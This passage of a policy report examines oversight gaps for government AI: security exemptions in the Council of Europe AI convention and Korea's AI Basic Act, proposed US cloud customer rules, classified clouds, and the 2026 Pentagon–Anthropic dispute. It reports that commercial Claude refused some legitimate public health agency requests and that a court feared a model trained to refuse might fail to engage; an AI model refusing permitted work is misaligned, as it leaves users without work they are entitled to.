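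The EU's legal limits prevented the Commission from negotiating rules for intelligence services, but they did not require the treaty to omit such rules. The EU has joined other Council of Europe treaties only for matters within its own powers, as it did in 2023 with the Istanbul Convention on violence against women, while its member states joined separately for the rest. Governments could have used the same arrangement here if they had wanted the treaty to cover their security services.

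### Criticism and replies

In March 2024, as the talks ended, civil society groups asked negotiators in an open letter to "unequivocally reject blanket exemptions regarding national security and defence". The network of European national human rights institutions warned of a gap in protection, particularly against heightened surveillance. Amnesty International objected to the research exclusion as well. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights wanted any exemption to be based in law, necessary and proportionate.

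The most detailed response came from the Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, its rapporteur, the Icelandic politician Ævarsdóttir (2024), wrote that she "cannot accept a full exemption of national security". She rejected the argument that national security is outside the Council of Europe's competence, because the Council, unlike the EU, has no general bar on dealing with it. The Council's human rights convention already applies to security measures, and so does its modernised data protection treaty, with some exceptions.

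Her committee's draft opinion proposed a new Article 3(2), which would have let a party restrict the convention's provisions only if an activity was "necessary to protect" its security or defence and respected international law. A government would have had to justify each restriction. The committee also proposed deleting the separate defence exclusion, so defence programmes would have faced the same test as intelligence ones.

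The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, also criticised the draft that month. The objections Ævarsdóttir reports concerned the draft's vague language, weak coverage of companies and lack of outright bans, not the security exemption.

The final treaty kept both exclusions. The drafters replied in their commentary that exempt activities remain subject to other international law, and the European Commission (2025) repeated this point when it proposed that the EU ratify the treaty. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". That description is accurate for the convention's own procedures but unfair to the law as a whole.

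The disagreement is over whether those procedures matter. The drafters said that they did not intend to create new human rights obligations. The Council of Europe's conference of non-governmental organisations took this as a reason to drop the exemption, since governments cannot need relief from duties they already have. A government could reply that, by the same logic, the exemption takes nothing away from anyone. The critics have the stronger argument, because a right to privacy is of limited use to someone who never learns that a model flagged them, and the convention's documentation and oversight duties exist to address that problem. Civil society groups did secure the condition itself, which Hoxtell counts as a victory for them.

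### Signatures and ratifications

On 23 October 2026 the convention was still not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, so four more parties must ratify. The convention would take effect about three months after that, which rules out 2026.

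Portfolio attributes the delay partly to the work of getting any treaty through national parliaments. It also draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a good reputation by signing, but ratifying would subject them to a conference that interprets their duties and monitors their compliance. Before they ratify, signatories must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but a secret military model would be unlikely to do so because the treaty does not cover defence.

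The EU's ratification leaves its members less choice over the convention's optional national security exemption, because the EU cannot apply the convention to their intelligence services. The European Commission describes security activities as "excluded". France and Germany could impose the same rules through national law, but neither has signed the convention separately. Signatories outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland and the UK, can choose whether to use the exemption. In their declarations, Norway, Ukraine and the EU do not commit to covering national security.

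### South Korea's Act and its decree

South Korea has not signed the convention. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Asia Business Daily. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the act's full title as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English edition (2026), Article 4 excludes from the act's scope AI that serves only national defence or national security and is specified by presidential decree.

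A system must meet both conditions. The National Assembly set the outer limit, which resembles "exclusively" in the EU AI Act, and the executive decides by decree what falls inside it. The Ministry of Science and ICT, the civilian ministry in charge of the Basic Act, drafts the decrees, and the president issues them after the cabinet discusses them. A defence ministry therefore needs the rest of the government to agree on the category, but it does not need parliament's approval. If a decree lets the ministry that uses a system certify its purpose, that ministry decides whether its own system qualifies.

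Exempt systems avoid duties that apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, a threshold also set by decree. Operators of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The Act's definition of an operator includes state agencies that do business in the AI industry, so the exclusion could matter for a public body. However, a ministry training a model for its own analysts might argue that it is not doing business in the industry.

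Even without the exclusion, these rules would not apply to the defence ministry's 2 × 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier example, because the threshold is five times higher. Exempt systems are also free from the separate duties on "high-impact" AI, which apply to listed uses whatever the size of the model. The US International Trade Administration (2025) lists risk assessment, safety measures and a local representative among the Act's requirements for businesses.

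The exemption mainly spares an agency from reporting its model's risks to a civilian ministry. It saves little money, since the maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000) and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported that some critics of the draft decree called AI "effectively unregulated" while others saw harm to competitiveness.

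### An option or a decree

The convention lets a government hold its security services to the common standard, but outsiders cannot tell which governments have done so. A Korean decree is public, so a lawyer can argue that a particular system falls outside it, and Korean courts can review whether the decree stays within the Act. This check is modest because a secret system is unlikely to reach court, but the convention has nothing comparable.

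The Korean category is easier to change. The cabinet approved a revised enforcement decree on 14 July 2026, less than six months after the Act took effect, and it was due to apply a week later. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) describes changes to procurement and support for start-ups, not defence. Another revision could widen or narrow the security category, as long as it covered only systems used solely for defence or security. A decree can also add to the high-impact uses that the Act regulates, because the list in CSET's translation ends with other areas "as prescribed by Presidential Decree".

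Neither the convention nor South Korea's AI Basic Act lets a civilian authority decide whether a disputed case is exempt. Under the convention, the party that wants the exemption decides whether it applies. In South Korea, the science ministry at least helps define the exempt category, and it could use the next revision to require agencies to tell it confidentially when they train a model above 10^26 FLOP that they consider exempt.

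## Classified government clouds and know-your-customer rules

Most of the rules described so far require information from whoever trains a model, but a government could also seek it from whoever rents out the computers. American intelligence agencies run most of their classified AI on commercial cloud companies' networks, so requiring those companies to report large training runs could in principle alert a civilian department to secret government projects.

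Since 2021 the United States has been trying to write know-your-customer rules that would require cloud providers to identify their customers and report certain uses, much as banks must. The rules are aimed only at foreign customers, so they would not cover a US agency even if it trained its model in an ordinary commercial data centre. Using a classified data centre would add secrecy as a further barrier to oversight.

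### How a classified cloud region works

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a company manages together and rents out. A classified region is a cloud region on separate premises for secret government work. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has run classified regions the longest. According to Amazon, AWS opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and its first Secret region in 2017, and has since added a second at each level. Amazon calls the 2014 region the first air-gapped commercial cloud (one with no connection to the public internet) accredited for classified work. AWS also runs two GovCloud regions for sensitive but unclassified government data.

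Data centres that host classified work are physically separate from unclassified networks and follow stricter security procedures, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report from May 2026. A company cannot quickly convert a commercial data centre to classified use, so agencies may wait a long time for hardware that the company's other customers already have.

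Before an agency puts secrets on a system, a government official has to authorise the system for information up to a given classification level, a step known as accreditation. Reviewers check how well the system protects secrets, including who can enter the building and how data gets in and out. They do not normally consider the size of the models the agency plans to train.

Engineers who work on classified government clouds need security clearances. The company usually owns the servers and the agency pays to use them, as in a public cloud, but Google, for example, also sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that customers can install in their own buildings. Microsoft opened a Top Secret version of its Azure cloud in 2021, and Oracle sells isolated regions to defence and intelligence customers.

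How much a cloud company sees of a customer's work depends on the service. In infrastructure as a service, the most basic kind, the customer controls the operating system, stored data and applications, while the company manages the hardware. AWS's cleared staff would know how many chips an agency had reserved and for how long, but they wouldn't necessarily see its code or data. They would still know enough to notice a large training run, since few other jobs occupy thousands of connected chips for weeks.

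More than one company may help supply a classified AI system. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks under a 2024 deal with AWS and the software company Palantir, which supplied the secure platforms and cloud services, as German explains in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026). Each company may know only part of what the customer is doing, and classification stops them from telling an uncleared regulator what they know.

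### The American customer rules

Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies began as a measure against hackers. Foreign attackers were renting American servers briefly, then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order also let Commerce restrict or ban accounts linked to foreign hacking.

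In section 4.2(c) of Order 14110, issued in October 2023, President Biden told Commerce to require cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own technical test, the rule would cover only models that exceeded the order's general threshold and were trained on a cluster large enough to be reportable. Foreign resellers of American computing power would have to send the same reports to their American supplier, which would pass them to Commerce.

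Commerce combined the two orders in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The bureau is the part of the department that handles export controls. Under the proposal, a cloud company would:

- collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify who the customer is
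- keep those records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it
- certify its procedures to Commerce every year, including the tools it uses to detect large training runs
- report a covered training run within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it

The training report would include the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the finished model. A company could not avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate, because "knowledge" included awareness that a covered run was highly probable. Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties.

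The know-your-customer provisions in both orders cover only foreign customers because they rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president power over transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Commerce could not have used the Act to question purely domestic customers. Order 14110's separate duty on American companies did not extend to agencies, so neither requirement applied to a US agency that rented machines to train a model for itself.

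### Status in late 2026

When Trump revoked Order 14110, he removed the legal basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which rest on Order 13984. A presidential notice published in the Federal Register in March 2025 still listed that order among the measures taken under the continuing national emergency over cyberattacks.

Commerce does not seem to have issued a final rule on customer identification or training reports. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from an identity-checking company, describes the final rule as still to come. If Commerce finishes the rule, it may well drop the training reports. While Order 14110 was still in force, CSET's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* similarly advised the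 bureau to start with customer identification alone and to explain more clearly what it wanted to achieve by monitoring AI.

Export controls have advanced further. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security finalised new terms for reviewing chip export licences in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). VOVE ID says that the licence conditions now include customer checks. These conditions apply to chips that leave the United States, not to foreign companies' use of chips in American data centres over the internet, so some have proposed controlling remote access as well. The House of Representatives passed one such proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, in 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it in that Congress. The bill also concerned access by foreign persons, so a similar law would not change the rules for American agencies.

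As a result, no federal rule in late 2026 appears to require a cloud company to report a customer's training run, whoever the customer is. The 2024 proposal is still worth working through because it is the most detailed American attempt at such a rule and a likely starting point for another. In each of the following cases, Commerce has adopted the proposal with the old threshold of 10^26 operations, and a customer rents enough computing power for a run of 2 × 10^26.

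### A US agency in a Top Secret region

If the NSA trained a model on intercepted messages in an AWS Top Secret region, AWS would first have to determine whether its customer is a "U.S. person". The proposal's definition includes any person located in the United States, and "person" covers organisations as well as individuals. The NSA has its headquarters in Maryland, so it qualifies as a U.S. person.

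AWS must then check the customer's "beneficial owners", meaning individuals who own at least a quarter of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. The NSA has no owners, and the officials who run it are Americans. Once the customer and its beneficial owners all count as US persons, none of the rules apply to the account, so AWS has nothing to report.

None of these steps depends on the region being classified, so the answer would be the same if the NSA trained the model on public text in an ordinary commercial region. The agency could then move the finished model to a classified region and adapt it there. A count of the chips in classified regions may therefore understate what an agency could train.

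The proposed rule covers only foreign customers, so the air gap would matter only if Congress or a president extended it to domestic ones. The proposal let Commerce inspect companies' identification procedures and request audits, which officials without clearances could not do in a Top Secret region. AWS also could not describe a classified run in an ordinary filing. A cleared office inside Commerce could receive the reports instead, so this obstacle is much easier to remove than the legal one.

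### An allied ministry on an air-gapped service

Allied governments also buy classified clouds from American companies. Australia announced in 2024 that AWS would build one for its defence and intelligence agencies. An allied defence ministry could use such a service, in its own country, to train a model for its analysts.

The ministry counts as a foreign customer because it is an organisation and not a US person. The proposal has no exception for governments, allies or secret work. Commerce could excuse a company or a type of account from the identity checks, after consulting the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and others, but it could not waive the training report. The ministry's supplier would therefore have to tell Commerce about the run, although Commerce would learn nothing about a similar run by the NSA. If the ministry belonged to an EU country, the US government would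 know about a model that the AI Act does not require anyone to report to the European Commission.

Whether this happened would depend on who supplied the machines.

| Supplier | Would Commerce get a training report? |
|---|---|
| The US company itself, or its foreign branch | Yes, because the rule covers products that a US person owns anywhere |
| A foreign subsidiary of the US company | No, because Commerce does not count foreign subsidiaries as US providers |
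| A foreign subsidiary that resells the parent's capacity | Yes, through the parent |
| The ministry, on machines it bought and runs itself | No, because it has no cloud account |

An allied intelligence service would be unlikely to accept a contract that revealed to a foreign commerce department the size and dates of its training runs and the names of the people in control. It would probably insist on a local subsidiary or buy the machines. The companies would have good reason to agree, since they would otherwise lose the sale. For this kind of customer, the reporting duty would probably have affected how companies wrote contracts more than what Commerce learned.

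### A foreign firm in a commercial region

The proposal was written mainly for private foreign customers. For example, a foreign AI company might open an account in a commercial region in Virginia and book chips for a training run. The cloud company checks the firm's identity, realises from the booking that the run will exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, and has 15 days to report it. A cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second would need at least 23 days for 2 × 10^26 operations, so Commerce would probably receive the report during training. A run just above 10^26 could in theory finish on the same cluster in under 12 days, before the report was due.

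Under the proposal, if an American cloud company invests in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in computing credits, it must report when it has reason to believe that the developer will use them for a covered model. It must also report if a model that started below the threshold turns out, during training, to be covered.

A firm could still have avoided a report by splitting the run between two smaller sites, whatever the total, because Order 14110's temporary test counted only clusters in a single data centre. Commerce could have closed this gap, since the proposal left the technical conditions to later rules.

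The firm might also rent the machines through an American subsidiary. The subsidiary would be a US person, and so would a manager living in California, whatever their nationality. If no foreign individual owned a quarter of the group, the account might pass as American. However, the training report covers transactions "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, and the cloud company must take reasonable care to find out who its customer is. Commerce would have had a good argument that the rules applied, but only if it had noticed the account.

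### The shortage of chips

Because of the gap in the customer rules, domestic agencies with enough chips can train models without any report from their cloud supplier. In May 2026 the agencies seemed to be short of chips. The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, but Congress still had to approve the money. The administration was also moving $800 million from other budgets to get computing capacity sooner.

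The CIA, the NSA and other agencies that work on classified clouds could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT there, because those versions required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chip. The chip needs a great deal of electricity and special liquid cooling, and the agencies lacked data centres that could support it. Past budgets had not set aside enough for suitable buildings, and even with immediate funding, AWS and other suppliers would have needed a long time to build them. Agencies could do some work on unclassified networks, though former officials warned that this risked exposing secrets.

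This is fairly good evidence that the classified clouds were not hosting a secret rival to the leading commercial models, because an agency with a large cluster of modern chips to spare is unlikely to have gone without the latest ChatGPT. It also means most of the powerful models in these regions came from companies, whose training runs fall under whatever rules apply to companies. Contracts set the terms on which the government gets those models.

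But this evidence comes from unnamed current and former officials, at a time when the agencies were asking for money and had a reason to stress the shortage. The White House called the report selectively sourced and unverified but did not specifically deny the shortage. The report mainly describes commercial classified clouds, so agencies might have other machines of their own. They might also not need Grace Blackwells. Anthropic's Mythos model can run on the previous generation of chips, and a cluster of those chips could train a capable model, only more slowly.

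### Amazon's expansion for the government

Amazon said on 24 November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025). It plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction starting in 2026. Amazon has not said how much capacity each will get, so a large share may go to GovCloud and never handle classified work.

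The $9 billion request is about a fifth of this sum, but the two should not be added together. Amazon is investing its own money and expects customers to pay to use the machines, and some of the $9 billion may well go to Amazon for that.

Amazon's figures work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, so $9 billion would pay for roughly 230 megawatts. If a modern chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, and performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, 230 megawatts would support about 115,000 chips. In theory, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four days, or about twelve at a third of their top speed. There would be fewer chips if part of the money went on other things, and they would be less useful for training if the agencies spread them over several sites. Still, officials requested the money so that analysts could use the newest models, and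 on paper it would also be enough to train a model above the threshold in Order 14110.

The gap in the customer rules is therefore small now but likely to grow. Executive Order 14110's cluster rule would at least have required Amazon to tell Commerce where its new machines were, but that rule is no longer in force either.

### Evidence that a classified region trains models

Amazon lists SageMaker, its service for training and customising models, among the products that agencies will get. Agencies can therefore train models in these regions, but the listing is not evidence that any agency has trained a large one. Most customers of such a service adapt an existing model or build a small, specialised one, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in a frontier training run.

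As far as is known, everyday use does not appear to involve training. In the systems that German describes, a commercial model answers questions by looking up documents in a secure library, and its parameters do not change. Such systems often delete the exchange afterwards. Agencies work this way partly for security, because a model trained on everyone's files might reveal one department's secrets to another. The Pentagon has nevertheless discussed training models on classified data.

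Several kinds of evidence would suggest large-scale training. A contract might reserve tens of thousands of chips at one site for months, whereas a service for analysts would normally use more or fewer chips as demand changed. An agency might advertise for cleared engineers who have trained very large models from scratch, or license huge amounts of ordinary text, which it would hardly need to answer questions about its own files. None of this evidence is conclusive. An order for fast connections between chips also proves little, because large models need them when people use them as well as during training.

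Power use could help a little in distinguishing AI training from analysts' use of models, because a training run keeps its chips busy day and night, while demand from analysts should fall at weekends. But agencies can fill quiet hours with other work, such as processing intercepted messages in bulk. Ansari's finding that power readings cannot separate AI training from a climate simulation also applies here.

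The best evidence would come from someone with access to the records, such as an agency's inspector general or one of the congressional intelligence committees. They wouldn't have to examine any secret data, because AWS's cleared staff could tell them how many chips the largest job had used and how long it had run.

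## Defence contracts with AI companies and the models they produce

Two lawsuits in 2026 made public some of the terms on which American security agencies get commercial models. In one, Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's response after the company refused to drop two restrictions on military use. In the other, the news site The Intercept sued for copies of the contracts.

### The awards of July 2025

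In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security missions, according to Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of these contracts and their amendments, many of which the government redacted heavily. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting".

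Besides buying software from the companies, the Pentagon could give them test data, briefings on its missions and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief officials on how their models performed, run simulated crises with them and forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest.

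All four contracts also refer to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Pentagon therefore expected from the start that the companies would adapt their models to military needs, but the phrase could mean anything from better instructions to further training.

Anthropic was ahead of the other three. Judge Rita Lin recorded the undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, its models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. After vetting the company for 18 months, the Pentagon cleared it for Top Secret work. Anthropic restricted military use of its models throughout,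 and the Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a security risk before March 2026.

### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could join GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff, only if the company accepted an "any lawful use" clause, which would override Anthropic's policy on military use. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause in every contract for AI services.

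Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. Its policy for military customers was already looser than its commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But the company insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

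Anthropic defended the two bans on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted the company's offer to work with it on reliability.

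Amodei's objection to domestic surveillance was mainly political. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology. In his emails to the Pentagon, he also raised the technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

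The Pentagon argued that it, and not a private company, must judge which tasks are safe for its AI tools, according to Judge Lin's account at the start of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Hegseth told senators that the dispute was like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", as quoted in Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*.

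That comparison fits Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons better than its refusal on surveillance. Aircraft makers do set limits on speed and load, and the weapons refusal was a similar claim about what Anthropic's product could safely do. The surveillance refusal was closer to telling the customer whom to target, although it ruled out a category of use rather than individual operations.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but insisted that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted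 each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

### The designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the Pentagon could do business with the company, as Noury (2026) reported in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*. A supply chain risk designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of defence systems, usually for fear of spying or sabotage. The Pentagon had never applied one to an American firm before.

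The formal notice, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

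The military did not stop using Claude straight away. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Anthropic had offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the changeover, with support from its engineers.

### The classified-network agreements of 2026

The Pentagon had already begun to line up replacements. In February, xAI reached a deal to put its Grok model on classified systems, and OpenAI reportedly completed its own deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called his company's deal "definitely rushed".

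On 1 May the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements under which eight companies would deploy their technology for "lawful operational use" on two tiers of classified network, known as Impact Levels 6 and 7. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the companies as SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle.

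These companies supply different things. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle run clouds, and some of them had worked on classified systems for years. Nvidia makes chips, and both it and the start-up Reflection work on open models, which customers can copy and alter. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), published before Oracle joined the list, reports that OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had announced in March. An unnamed person familiar with another company's agreement said it called for human oversight when AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for respect for constitutional rights. Those terms sound close to what Anthropic wanted, but whether they restrict anything the law allows would depend on the exact wording.

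In July Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements. Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about them beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She also asked whether the terms were the same for every company, whether the Pentagon had offered any of them language it had denied to Anthropic, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model.

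The changeover continued through the summer. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, including everything on Maven, a military system that Palantir supplies (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish by the end of the month.

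Michael argued that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because the leading model can change within months. That is a good reason to have several suppliers. Having several also means that when one supplier insists on a restriction, a competitor on the same network usually does not.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two places because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws.

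| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's directives, and the designation under a defence procurement statute | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
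| Outcome | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Free speech claim | The government unlawfully retaliated against a critic | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

Judge Lin found the government's evidence thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government first argued that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, but it retreated from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only remaining argument was that it did not trust the company. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models shortly before the designation and kept negotiating a contract afterwards. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another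 vendor.

The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude, within the meaning of the act, when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, regardless of its motives. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage" when the military needed it.

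The two opinions seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could enforce its restrictions, but they can both be right. In the California case it was undisputed that the usage policy was purely contractual, that the company had no technical means of enforcing it on military systems, and that it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training. A developer that cannot change an installed model can still build refusals into the next one before delivery.

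The evidence that it had done so to the government's harm is less clear. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The incident the government stressed in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Amodei has said the company never objected to a particular operation, so the two sides either remember the episode differently or mean different things by an objection.

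Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk becoming an official national security threat, which she did not think Congress intended. Her objection also applies to other developers, because on the majority's reading any developer that trains its models to refuse anything "manipulates" them. OpenAI says that its tools refuse uses that cross its own published limits. The defense secretary must also find a significant risk and rule out less intrusive measures, so OpenAI is not in immediate danger, but its refusals now depend partly on whether the current secretary, or a later one, tolerates them.

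On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also argues that the secretary skipped required notice, that the ruling conflicts with the court's precedents on due process, and that the judges ignored plain evidence of retaliation. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

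If the September ruling stands, the government can keep Anthropic out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' defence work. Judge Lin's decision struck down the wider ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company. That ban was a serious threat to Anthropic, which put its possible losses in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA kept using Anthropic's models although it is part of the Pentagon. In April 2026 Axios reported, citing two sources, that the agency was using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* summarises that report.

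In May the New York Times reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally approved Anthropic's continued supply to the NSA. One reason was that classified networks were short of new chips and Mythos could run on older ones. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, the two sides were finalising a contract that barred the model from processing Americans' data and omitted the "any lawful use" wording. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies.

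That ban appears stricter than the limit Anthropic had asked for, which covered only mass surveillance. The NSA inevitably picks up some Americans' messages when it monitors foreigners, so it could hardly obey a literal ban while using the model on intercepted communications. The contract may define the term narrowly, or the agency may use Mythos for work that involves little personal data, such as finding software flaws. Outsiders cannot tell how much the clause prevents without seeing the contract's text.

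In early June, another report said the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

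Anthropic's supporters can fairly ask why the government considered the company too untrustworthy for the Pentagon's office software but acceptable for secret hacking work. Judge Lin treated the government's talks about Mythos as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. The government could answer that it accepted a known risk for one agency that had no good alternative, and that this is different from accepting the risk across the whole department. That answer is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with the claim in the March designation that no measure short of removal was reasonably available.

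### What governs a government model variant

A government model variant is a commercial model that the developer or the agency has altered, configured or further trained for government use. Because of the lawsuit, more is publicly known about Claude Gov than about any other variant.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Refused some of the public health agency's requests | Tailored to refuse fewer legitimate government requests |
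| Live safeguards | Detect harmful activity and can sometimes step in | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot step in |
| Usage policy in January 2026 | General restrictions | Fewer restrictions, plus the two disputed bans |
| Anthropic's view of use | Its safeguards monitor activity | No direct view of the Pentagon's use |

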